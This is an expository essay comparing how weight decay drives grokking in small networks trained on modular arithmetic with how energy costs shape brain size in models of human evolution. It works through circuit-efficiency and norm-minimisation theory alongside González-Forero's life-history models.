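# Weight decay in grokking compared with the metabolic cost of brains

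## Grokking, weight decay and the energy cost of brains

In grokking, a neural network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples early on but still fails on examples it has not seen. Much later, after a long period of training with no apparent progress, its accuracy on unseen examples climbs to almost the same level. One explanation is weight decay, a training technique that steadily shrinks the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. On this account, memorizing the examples takes larger parameters than computing the rule behind them, so the shrinking removes the memorized solution and leaves the one that computes the rule.

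Biologists have a similar account of brain evolution. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, and natural selection tends to keep an ability that requires more of it only where the benefits outweigh the extra energy used. In both cases, a penalty seems to push a learner or a lineage toward economical solutions. It is harder to say whether weight decay plays the same role in a network as energy use does in models of brain evolution, because that depends on what each penalty acts on and how.

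### A network that learns clock arithmetic

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, except that the dial has 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 50 + 80 makes 130, which goes once round the dial and lands on 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a random 30% of them. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, which gives about 3,830 sums for training and 8,939 for testing. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no hint that 51 comes after 50.

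Nanda and colleagues' network had memorized its training set by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training sums). Its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI first reported the effect in *Grokking*. In their most dramatic run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took close to a million steps to reach that level and improved very little before step 100,000. The wait for generalization depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. For addition, Nanda and colleagues found upper and lower limits on the amount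 of data that produces the effect. With 60% of the sums or more, the network generalized at once, and with 10 or 20% it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

In the original report on grokking, Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for the division run to show how late generalization can begin, so grokking can happen without weight decay. But when they compared ways of helping a network generalize, weight decay helped the most, more than halving the number of examples needed relative to most of the alternatives. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization, a technique that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. An explanation of grokking in terms of cost has to account for the results of both papers.

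### What weight decay adds to training

For every sum, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the training sums. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and all the others have 0, the network puts 99.5% on the right answer, for a loss of about 0.005. If that logit rises to 20, the answer is no more correct, but the loss drops to about 0.0000002. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the logits up even when every training answer is right, most easily by making the parameters larger.

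Weight decay pushes the other way. Its usual measure of size is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. In the form that Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give, with λ for the coefficient,

total loss = fit to data + (λ/2) × (parameter norm)²

where "fit to data" is the loss just described (lower is better) and λ is the penalty strength. The slope of the second term with respect to any parameter θ is λθ. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore multiplies each parameter by (1 − ηλ), on top of whatever change improves the fit. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1 and a step size of 0.001, so each parameter lost a thousandth of its value at every step. A parameter with nothing else acting on it would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. To stay large, it needs the training data to keep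 pushing it up. (Their optimizer, AdamW, applies the shrinking separately from the rest of the update, so for their runs the formula is a guide and not an identity.)

### Two ways to get the sums right

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into outputs by a particular algorithm. The crudest circuit for modular addition is a lookup table, which stores that 50 and 80 give 17, that 3 and 9 give 12, and so on for all 3,830 training sums. This memorizing circuit gets every training sum right but is useless on the other 8,939, and it needs another entry for every extra training example.

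The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had learned a different circuit, which uses trigonometry. The input layer first turns each number a into a rotation by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It records the resulting position on a circle as the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). If k = 1, the circle is the 113-position dial, while if k = 14, adding one to a moves the hand 14 positions instead of one.

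Next the network combines the rotations. Turning by wa and then by wb amounts to turning by w(a + b), and the middle layers work out where that lands from the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The wrap-around takes care of itself, because 113 positions always make a whole number of turns.

Finally, the network reads off the answer by turning the hand back by wc for each candidate c and computing cos(w(a + b − c)). At the right answer the hand is back where it started and the cosine is 1, its maximum. With a single circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than two wrong answers, which always get 0.998. The network added up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5, and the answer one position further on gets about −2.

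The evidence for this reading is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. Networks trained from other random starting points used different frequencies but the same method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered and shows that a transformer trained on modular multiplication first converts the problem into addition using discrete logarithms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers it receives as pictures.

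Nanda and colleagues tracked the growth of the trigonometric circuit by removing its five frequencies at successive points in training and measuring how well the rest of the network still handled the training sums. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rest of the network got steadily worse at these sums as the trigonometric circuit took over, while test performance stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the remaining memorization disappeared and the test loss suddenly fell. The sum of squared parameters declined during the first period and dropped sharply during the second, from which Nanda and colleagues inferred that weight decay drives both. The timing alone would not prove this. Better evidence comes from their run without weight decay (λ = 0), in which the trigonometric circuit apparently never formed. Varma and colleagues later described the idea in terms of circuit efficiency,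 the size of logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm.

### What a brain costs

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, or 2% of a 70 kg body. It uses about 49 of the 250 milliliters of oxygen that the resting body consumes each minute, which is the source of the familiar figure of 20% of the body's energy. The review *Synapses* gives this arithmetic and adds that skeletal muscle uses the same share of oxygen but makes up 40% of body weight. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the brain accounts for 19 to 24% of the body's resting energy use in humans and 9 to 13% in chimpanzees.

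Most of the brain's energy use is maintenance cost, the energy needed to keep a capacity once it exists. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% over its resting level. By the figures in *From fossils to mind*, children's brains use more than 60% of the body's resting metabolism when their neurons are forming connections fastest. This suggests that brains also have a high acquisition cost, the energy needed to build or learn a capacity.

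Evolutionary models therefore weigh the benefits of cognition (food, safety, offspring) against the energy that brain tissue uses. In the simplest version, the best brain size is the one at which the benefit of slightly more tissue would exactly offset the energy it uses. Some hypotheses also specify where that energy came from. The expensive-tissue hypothesis, for example, proposes that human ancestors offset the energy demands of larger brains with smaller guts. The training formula has a similar structure, with one term for performance and another for the weight penalty. Weight decay also acts continuously, like the brain's energy use, shrinking every parameter at every step whether or not the current examples use it.

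### "Intelligence from starvation"

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) makes the comparison explicitly. Liu and colleagues trained many small networks with different learning speeds and amounts of weight decay and sorted the results into four phases. In "comprehension", training and test accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, and less than 1,000 steps apart. In "grokking", both pass 90% within the same limit, but test accuracy lags further behind. In "memorization", networks fit only the training data, and in "confusion", they don't fit even that. The paper calls the first two phases together a "Goldilocks zone", which its abstract describes as "reminiscent of 'intelligence from starvation' in Darwinian evolution", where limited resources lead to more efficient solutions.

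The claim appears only in that sentence. The paper's body and appendices do not return to the phrase, define the resource that is supposed to be scarce, or cite any work in biology. Liu and colleagues kept the sentence in the abstract of the conference version, including the word "reminiscent", which implies a likeness but not a shared mechanism.

Their experiments fit the phrase only loosely. They varied the learning speed of different parts of the network as well as the weight decay, so "starvation" would have to cover slow learning along with small parameters. A moderate amount of weight decay sped up generalization considerably in their transformer but not in the simplified model behind their theory, and they left this difference for further study. They also regarded grokking itself as an undesirable phase that comes from badly tuned settings, so if scarcity has a benefit here, it is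 better generalization and not the delay before it.

Two of the same researchers have since developed the idea. Liu's talk slides, *Intelligence from hunger* (2023), describe three regimes: with too few resources a network learns nothing, with too many it memorizes everything, and in between it has to find cleverer ways to compute. Liu noted that large language models seem to contradict this pattern and suggested that they were still "too hungry". In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) compared how different models represent facts such as family relationships and found signs that they converge on equivalent representations. They hypothesized that starvation explains this convergence and added, as the 2022 abstract does not, that the resources may be scarce in themselves or other tasks may compete for them.

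### Five questions

"Reminiscent" is a low bar. Whether the two prices work alike comes down to five questions.

1. Does the cost choose between solutions that perform equally well? The lookup table and the trigonometric circuit both get every training sum right, so the training answers alone cannot decide between them, and parameter norm might. The biological counterpart is a pair of brains that bring in the same food and leave the same number of offspring on different amounts of energy. Such ties may be rarer in nature. An animal that fails in a new situation suffers for it, so selection can reward generalization directly, whereas a network's errors on the test sums never enter its loss.

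2. Does the cost trade off against performance? In evolutionary models it must: a duller brain can win if it is cheap enough. The training formula allows the same exchange, since a worse fit is acceptable when the norm falls by enough to make up for it. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, saw a small case of it. Their network had to say whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. Just before it generalized, its training loss rose slightly while its parameters shrank. The penalty in that experiment was on the sum of absolute values, however, and not on the squared norm.

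3. Does raising the price change the winner? A larger λ might only shorten the wait for an outcome that was coming anyway. There are signs that it can do more. For addition modulo 53, where there are far fewer sums to memorize, Nanda and colleagues never saw generalization at λ = 1 but did see it at λ = 5. They suspected that the smaller lookup table was cheap enough to survive the weaker penalty. The effect does not run in one direction for ever, either. Pearce and colleagues report that a network with too much weight decay learns nothing at all, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) gives the same picture in its summary of recent work.

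4. What exactly does the cost fall on? A brain spends physical energy. Weight decay penalizes the size of stored numbers, and a parameter of 3 takes no more electricity to store than a parameter of 0.003. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, in *Grokking as Compression*, argue that the squared-weight norm has no natural interpretation as information or computation either. The price can even depend on how the network is written down. Pearce and colleagues found that their one-layer network for modular addition did not generalize, even with weight decay, until they replaced at least one of its weight matrices with a product of two. The measure of size matters as well: when Nanda and colleagues penalized absolute values instead of squares, none of their runs grokked, although a penalty of that kind had served Pearce and colleagues well on the strings of digits.

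5. Is there a limited budget that other functions compete for? Energy that goes to the brain is not available for muscle, growth or reproduction. The coefficient λ sets a price but no ceiling, and the norm can grow for as long as the improvement in fit is worth it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that parameter norm is the only constraint they consider, and name others that real networks face, such as interference between circuits. Something closer to a budget appears in Song, Liu and colleagues, in *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law*, where the parts of a composite task compete for a network's neurons, and the loss on each part is inversely proportional to the number it gets. A network that does nothing except add modulo 113 has no second task to feed.

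## Mathematical theory: which solution a parameter-norm penalty selects

Two of these questions have exact answers in small models: whether a penalty can select between solutions that perform equally well, and whether a larger penalty coefficient changes which one is selected. The answers differ between models, mostly because the penalty grows differently as a circuit gets stronger.

### A model with two circuits

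Varma and colleagues built a deliberately minimal model in which grokking occurs. It has two fixed tables in place of a network, one for the generalizing circuit and one for the memorizing circuit. For every training sum, both tables give a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to the other 112. For a test sum, the generalizing table again gives 1 to the right answer, while the memorizing table gives 1 to a wrong one. Training cannot change the tables. It can only turn them up or down, through a weight w_G on the generalizing table and a weight w_M on the memorizing table:

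logits = w_G × (generalizing table) + w_M × (memorizing table)

On a training sum, the right answer gets w_G + w_M, so the fit to the training data depends only on this total. Weights of 9 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and 9. On a test sum, the model is right only if w_G is larger than w_M.

The two circuits need different parameter norms to produce the same logit. In a simple κ-layer network with no constant terms, whose units pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Making the output w times as large therefore only requires multiplying the parameters by w^(1/κ). Varma and colleagues used the same scaling in their model, where a circuit at weight w has parameter norm w^(1/κ) × P, and P is its norm at weight 1. They chose κ = 1.2, with P_G = 1 for the generalizing circuit and P_M = 2 for the memorizing circuit, so the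 memorizing circuit needs twice the norm.

The generalizing circuit also grows more slowly than the memorizing circuit. Each weight is the product of two numbers that gradient descent adjusts separately, and the gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows growth. One number starts at 0 in both circuits. The other starts at 1 in the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 in the generalizing circuit.

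With these settings the model groks. The memorizing circuit fits the training sums early, while the generalizing circuit grows noticeably only from about step 2,500 and then replaces it. Test loss drops late, and the total norm falls. Varma and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. When they raised P_G to 4, so that generalizing required more parameter norm than memorizing, the generalizing circuit never grew and test loss stayed high. When they gave both circuits the same starting values, test loss fell together with training loss from the beginning. In this model, generalization results from the difference in required norm, and is delayed by the generalizing circuit's slow start. Varma and colleagues offer the model as a check that these ingredients are enough for grokking, and do not expect it to predict the curves of real networks.

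### The best mix of the two

The total loss of the model is

fit(w_G + w_M) + (λ/2) × (P_G² × w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² × w_M^(2/κ))

With κ = 1.2, the exponent 2/κ is 5/3. Suppose the two weights have to add up to 9. The fit is then the same however they divide it, and only the squared norm in the second bracket varies:

| w_G | w_M | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 |
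| 9 | 0 | 38.9 |

The cheapest mix is 8 and 1. Dropping the memorizing circuit altogether costs slightly more, because with an exponent above 1 each extra unit of weight costs more than the one before it. The ninth unit of the efficient circuit is dearer than the first unit of the wasteful one. At the optimum, a little more weight costs the same on either side:

P_G² × w_G^((2−κ)/κ) = P_M² × w_M^((2−κ)/κ)

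Rearranging gives the best ratio:

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)) = 2³ = 8

This agrees with Varma and colleagues' proof, in their appendix, that for any number of circuits, each circuit's weight is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which here is 1/P³. For the run with P_G = 4, the formula gives a ratio of 1/8. The generalizing circuit should therefore still have been present at the end of that run, but far too small to get a test sum right.

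When κ is 2 or more, each extra unit of weight adds no more to the squared norm than the one before it. Splitting the weight between circuits therefore never lowers the norm, and the circuit that needs less norm takes all the weight. With κ = 3 and a total weight of 9, the generalizing circuit alone has a squared norm of 4.3, against 8 for the mix of 8 and 1. If κ were literally the number of layers, every network with two or more layers would fall in this range. The value 1.2 is a modeling choice, and the theory alone does not determine whether a real network ends with one circuit or a blend.

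The penalty strength λ affects the total but not the ratio. In the simulation, λ is 0.005, and the loss above is lowest at a total of about 8.8, which gives the right answer to a training sum a probability of 98%. At ten times that λ, the best total is about 6.6 and the probability is 86%. At λ = 5, the total shrinks to about 0.13 and the model is barely better than a guess. The generalizing circuit holds eight ninths of the weight in all three cases, because which circuit leads depends on their relative efficiency, while λ changes how confident the model is. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that the critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient, should not depend on λ.

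The cancellation assumes that both circuits give identical logits on the training data and respond to scaling with the same κ. If κ differed between the circuits, the best ratio would shift with the total, and λ would matter again.

### A model in which the price changes the winner

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model without that tie. The task is to label examples +1 or −1. Every example has one reliable feature, equal to the label times a small number ε, and many that are pure noise. One set of runs uses 400 examples and 360 noise features, which are enough to match most of the training labels by coincidence.

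The model multiplies the reliable feature by a product of two parameters, u × v, so that feature supplies a share θ = εuv of the label. The cheapest way to reach a given θ is to make u and v equal, and the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) then comes to λθ/ε. This cost rises in a straight line. The first sliver of the reliable feature is as expensive as the last, and a weaker signal is more expensive throughout. What the first sliver is worth depends on q, roughly the share of the labels that the noise features leave unexplained. The best θ is

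θ = 1 − λ/(εq), or 0 if that is negative

With 360 noise features and 400 examples, q is about 0.1. For a signal of ε = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.001 is just large enough to stop the model from using the reliable feature at all, leaving only the noise features. For ε = 0.1, the same penalty leaves θ at about 0.9.

Here a stronger penalty does change which solution is selected, shifting it from the reliable feature to the noise features. This happens because the noise features fit the training labels less well but have a smaller norm. The two-circuit model rules out this tradeoff by assuming that both circuits fit the training data equally well.

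### Sliding along the zero-loss set

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) examines how training reaches the lowest-penalty solution, beginning with a network that has just two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, so the zero-loss set (all parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly) is a straight line through (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The network computes addition only at (1, 1). At (0, 2), it doubles its second input, so it outputs 10 for 3 + 5.

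Musat starts the weights at (−1, 1). The error on the example pushes both weights up equally, and within about ten steps they are near (0, 2), with almost no training error left. Weight decay then moves them to (1, 1) over a few hundred steps, and the test error falls. The squared norm is 4 at (0, 2) and 2 at (1, 1), the lowest value on the line.

The error gradient is the same for both weights, so it never changes the difference between them. Only weight decay shrinks that difference, in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. Halving λ therefore doubles the time needed to shrink the difference by a given factor, but barely changes the final weights. The penalty also pulls the sum of the weights slightly below 2, by an amount that approaches zero as λ does. If λ were exactly zero, the network would stay at (0, 2).

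In a real network, the zero-loss set is curved and has many dimensions. Musat's proof that the same thing happens there rests on two facts. First, this kind of training never increases the total loss, so a network that starts on the zero-loss set never has a training error larger than its initial penalty. If λ is small, this keeps the network close to the set. Second, close to the set, the slope of the error is perpendicular to the set. The error therefore holds the network to the set, and only weight decay moves it along the set, in the direction that lowers the norm fastest.

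The proof assumes squared error, infinitely small steps, a λ that approaches zero, and a smooth network with enough parameters to fit every training output. Squared error is the most problematic assumption because the loss that Nanda and colleagues used never quite reaches zero, so their network strictly speaking has no zero-loss set. Musat lists this as a limitation.

Two experiments suggest that this account is still useful. Musat trained small networks on modular addition, using squared error but non-smooth units, and compared each update with the predicted direction. The match was closest while the networks were grokking. Musat then removed memorization from the process in a simulation of addition modulo 37. At every step, the second layer was set to fit the training sums exactly, so training error was always zero, and only the first layer moved, in the direction that lowered the norm.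 Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps. By about step 2,000, lowering the norm alone had arranged the numbers in circles in the first layer, as in the trigonometric circuit, and test accuracy was perfect.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for a broad class of losses. When λ is small, the parameters first move as they would without weight decay and settle on a solution. At a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along the set of such solutions toward a lower norm. The network stays at its first solution if λ is taken to zero before training time is taken to infinity, but ends at a low-norm solution if the limits are taken in the reverse order. Given enough time, even an arbitrarily small positive penalty therefore affects which solution the network reaches.

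Under the theorem, the drift may stop where no small move lowers the norm, even if a solution with a lower norm exists elsewhere. Boursier and colleagues stress that the result concerns only optimization and does not imply any improvement on test data. Test performance does improve in their own example, in which they hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 table built from three underlying patterns and trained a model to fill them in, with λ = 0.001. The training error vanished at about time 1. From about time 100, all but three of the model's patterns began to fade, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the table. The penalty helped because penalizing squared parameters in this model amounts to favoring solutions with few patterns, and the table was built from only three.

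### Why the change is sudden

Boursier and colleagues exclude classification tasks that the network can get entirely right, because without a penalty the parameters would then grow without limit. Lyu, Jin and colleagues cover these tasks as well as regression in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), for smooth networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their parameters. They start the network with parameters α times the usual size, where α is large, and use a small λ.

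Large parameters make the output so sensitive that tiny adjustments are enough to fit the training data. In this early phase the network behaves like a linear model built on whatever features it had at the start, and these are often the wrong ones. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the parameters by a factor of e^(−λt). Once that has undone the initial enlargement, tiny adjustments no longer suffice and the features have to change. This happens when αe^(−λt) is about 1, which gives

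t ≈ (1/λ) × log α

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the wait is about 4,600 units of time. Lyu and colleagues prove that the network still has its early solution shortly before the wait ends, and that shortly afterward it is close to one that meets the conditions for the lowest norm. As α grows, the switch takes up a smaller share of the wait, which would explain why grokking looks abrupt. When they trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, a larger α or a smaller λ delayed the jump in test accuracy, as the formula predicts.

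Their setting also gives a reason to doubt that small parameters are good in themselves. Halving every parameter in these networks scales all the logits down together and leaves their order unchanged, so a network can give the same answers at a low norm as at a high one. Two solutions can differ, however, in the norm they need to give the right answer the same lead over the wrong ones. This measure is close to circuit efficiency as Varma and colleagues define it.

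If λ sets how long grokking takes, it can appear to set the outcome whenever training stops after a fixed number of steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of several penalties. None grokked at λ = 0.01 or below, all did between 0.1 and 1, three did at 2, and none did at 5. The failures at low λ may only be runs that stopped too early. The same could be true of addition modulo 53, which Nanda and colleagues' networks learned only under a stronger penalty. Their suspicion that the lookup table survives a weaker penalty does not fit the two-circuit model, in which the same circuit leads at every λ. The failures at high λ need a different explanation.

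### Leftover error and new features

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, offer one. They look at the small error that remains after a network has fitted its training data. Weight decay always holds the outputs a little short of their targets, and the shortfall is uneven. Pracher and colleagues split the target into patterns (for modular addition, waves of different frequencies) and ask what fraction of each is still missing after the initial fit. For a simple network with D layers trained on squared error, the answer is

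Dλ / (s + Dλ)

where s measures how strongly the network's present features allow it to change its output along that pattern. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, a pattern with s = 10 is missing 0.2% of its target, and a pattern with s = 0.02 is missing half. (λ here is scaled to match the units of s.) The error that weight decay leaves behind is concentrated in the patterns that the network represents worst.

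That error continues to act on the parameters. Pracher and colleagues assume that correcting it also strengthens the features for the pattern in question. Under that assumption, s grows until this strengthening is balanced by the shrinkage from weight decay. Test answers start to be correct when s passes some threshold before reaching that balance. In this theory, weight decay both wears down the memorized solution and maintains the error signal from which the network learns new features. This is compatible with Musat's geometry, where the same leftover error counteracts the pull of the penalty and keeps the network on the zero-loss set.

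The theory predicts a wait proportional to 1/(step size × λ) and two upper limits on λ. The network never generalizes if λ exceeds one limit, because s levels off below the threshold, and cannot even fit the training data if λ exceeds the other. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of step size and λ. They found a region of memorization, a band of grokking and regions of failure, arranged much as the theory predicts. The waits followed the predicted scaling in these networks and also in 1,890 transformers, although the derivation does not strictly apply to transformers.

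*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives a slow rate set by step size and λ from an exactly solvable model. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Pracher and colleagues point out, linear models show the same scaling and learn no features. Their network for addition modulo 97 provides a more direct observation. Its wave-like structure kept sharpening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, even though its training accuracy had already leveled off for much of that time.

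### When a smaller norm helps

Suppose the rule behind Musat's single example had been "double the second number". The example would be unchanged, since doubling 1 also gives 2, so the network would take the same path. It would arrive near (0, 2), which is now the right rule, but then drift away to the wrong one at (1, 1), and nothing in the total loss would bring it back.

Lyu and colleagues produced this reversal in training and named it "misgrokking". They used a simple classifier in which weight decay eventually favors solutions that rely on few inputs. When the label depended on 3 inputs out of 100,000, the classifier memorized its 256 training examples and much later reached 100% test accuracy. They then generated labels from a direction spread across all the inputs, with a wide gap between the two classes. Test accuracy was 100% early on but fell with further training to nearly 50%,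 which is chance level. Both experiments used the same type of network and the same penalty, and whether a lower norm helped depended only on the data. On some other tasks, the solution with the lowest norm only memorizes.

The solution a penalty selects depends on the norm as well as the data. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) study linear models with far more inputs than examples and a true rule that uses only a small fraction of those inputs. They construct a family of norms that differ in a single setting. In the limit of large problems, every norm in the family selects a solution with no training error. That solution recovers the true rule exactly if the setting is on one side of a threshold, but does as badly as a model that always answers zero if it is on the other. For more conventional norms, they find that the late gain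 in accuracy is larger when the true rule uses few inputs and the norm favors solutions that also use few.

For transformers, a suitable norm may not be enough for generalization, even on a suitable task. A transformer combines the symbols it reads in a weighted average, with weights set by a mechanism called attention. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, prove for a one-layer version that every symbol on which the answer depends must receive at least a certain share of the attention. Otherwise, two inputs with different answers produce nearly the same average, and later layers with parameters of limited size cannot distinguish them. Their converse, that enough attention and a suitable norm together guarantee generalization, depends on an added assumption about how the later layers train. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization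 Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, treat a much broader class of networks trained with weight decay. Their guarantee of delayed generalization also requires more than a small penalty term. The data and the architecture must meet certain conditions, and training must stay near a perfect fit for long enough.

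## Mathematical models: how energy cost shapes the evolution of brains

The most detailed mathematical model of human brain evolution represents energy as a limited budget rather than as a penalty term like the one that weight decay adds to training.

### An energy budget for a growing brain

González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann (2017), in *A model for brain life history evolution*, follow a female from birth to menopause. They divide her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else, which they call somatic tissue. At every age her resting body uses a certain amount of energy. Upkeep of the tissue she already has comes first and growth gets the remainder, so each tissue grows at the rate

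growth = share × (resting energy − upkeep of all tissues) / energy needed to build 1 kg

where the share is the fraction of growth energy that goes to that tissue. Genes set the three shares at each age. González-Forero and colleagues then computed the schedule of shares that no alternative can outcompete, which here means the one that gives the most offspring over a lifetime.

Brain tissue is useful in the model because it supports skills for obtaining food. A fixed fraction of the brain's energy goes to these skills, and it has to cover both learning new ones and remembering old ones:

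skill growth = (fraction × brain energy − memory cost × skill) / learning cost

The learning cost is the energy needed to gain one unit of skill, which makes it an acquisition cost. The memory cost is the energy needed to keep that unit for a year, a maintenance cost. Skill then feeds back into the energy supply. Resting energy depends on body mass, multiplied by an efficiency between 0 and 1:

efficiency = competence / (difficulty + competence)

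Competence rises with skill. Difficulty describes the environment, and a mother's help lowers it in the early years.

The memory term has the same form as weight decay, since it removes a fixed proportion of skill per unit of time. A later version of the model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), measures skill in terabytes, with a memory cost of 50 megajoules per terabyte per year and a learning cost of 250 megajoules per terabyte. If the brain stopped spending energy on skills, they would shrink at a rate of 50/250 a year, and about 63% would be gone after five years. A parameter in Nanda and colleagues' network lost the same proportion in 1,000 steps when nothing else acted on it. But maintaining skills takes energy that could have gone to other tissues, whereas the training data can keep one parameter from shrinking without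 using up anything the other parameters need.

### Costly memory and larger brains

Once learning stops, memory takes up the whole skill budget, which gives

adult skill = fraction × energy use per kg of brain × brain mass / memory cost

In the 2024 version, half of the brain's energy goes to skills, and a kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of somatic tissue. A 1.3 kg brain can therefore maintain about 4.1 terabytes of skill. If memory took twice as much energy to maintain, the same brain could maintain only half of that, and keeping all 4.1 terabytes would take a 2.6 kg brain. This is why the model favors larger brains when memory takes more energy, but only up to a point. Beyond that, a child cannot acquire enough skill to feed her body as her mother's help declines, and the best schedule is to reproduce early with hardly any growth of brain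 or body.

Raising λ never increases the parameter norm of the solution with the lowest total loss. Raising the memory cost likewise lowers adult skill, but it can make the brain bigger. The closest counterpart of parameter norm in this model is therefore the amount of skill an animal keeps, rather than brain size, which biologists can estimate from fossil skulls. Raising the learning cost shrinks the brain and body together, so their relative size stays about the same.

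The difficulty of the environment has a similar effect to the energy that memory uses. A harder environment requires more skill and so a larger brain, until no brain the animal could fuel would be enough. Very effective skills favor a smaller brain, because the animal needs fewer of them.

González-Forero and colleagues ran the model in two versions. Competence grows as a power of skill in one version and exponentially in the other, where additional learning goes on paying off for longer. Both produce a childhood, an adolescence and an adulthood:

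| | Power version | Exponential version | Observed in women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at maturity (years) | 9.9 | 9.7 | 7–13 |
| Age at adulthood (years) | 23.4 | 17.3 | about 17 |
| Brain starts growing (years) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Brain stops growing (years) | 7.2 | 7.3 | about 17 |
| Adult body mass (kg) | 53.2 | 67.8 | 51.1 |
| Adult brain mass (kg) | 1.02 | 1.53 | 1.31 |

Thirteen of the parameters behind these figures came from published data on human females. González-Forero and colleagues chose eight others by trial and error to give roughly human growth curves, so the match in adult brain mass is weak evidence for the model. A more informative result is that the model can produce a human-like life history with realistic energy requirements for tissue when individuals get help only from their mothers. The model clearly fails on the timing of brain growth, which starts too late, perhaps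 because it leaves out social life or underestimates how much energy small children use.

### Is brain size itself under selection?

The 2017 model calculates only the end point of evolution. González-Forero's 2024 version also simulates the path to it, starting from brains and bodies the size of those of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. In its main run, adult brain mass rises from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg.

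The chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant in this model, and fertility is proportional to the mass of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Nothing else affects fitness directly. Brain size evolves only because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. In simplified form,

change in brain size = mutation supply × sum over ages of (genetic covariance of brain size with follicles × effect of follicles on fitness)

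If every covariance is zero, brain size does not change. The covariance comes from development, because the energy an animal obtains with her skills also builds her follicles. The covariance favors human-sized brains when individuals face more of their food-getting challenges alone and the returns on learning diminish more slowly, perhaps because culture supplies more to learn. Cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on the skills of others. Even under the conditions that lead to human-sized brains, a lineage whose ancestors had small bodies can lose its brain altogether.

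González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, describe the large brain in this model as a spandrel, a by-product of selection for something else. They acknowledge that the model's assumptions about survival and fertility rule out direct selection on brain size. They also distinguish direct selection from total selection, which includes effects that pass through development. Total selection mostly favored larger brains early in the simulated expansion and slightly opposed them toward the end. The equations are therefore compatible with the view that brains evolved because they helped people find food. The substantive disagreement is over whether a better brain also helps its owner survive, an effect that the model leaves out.

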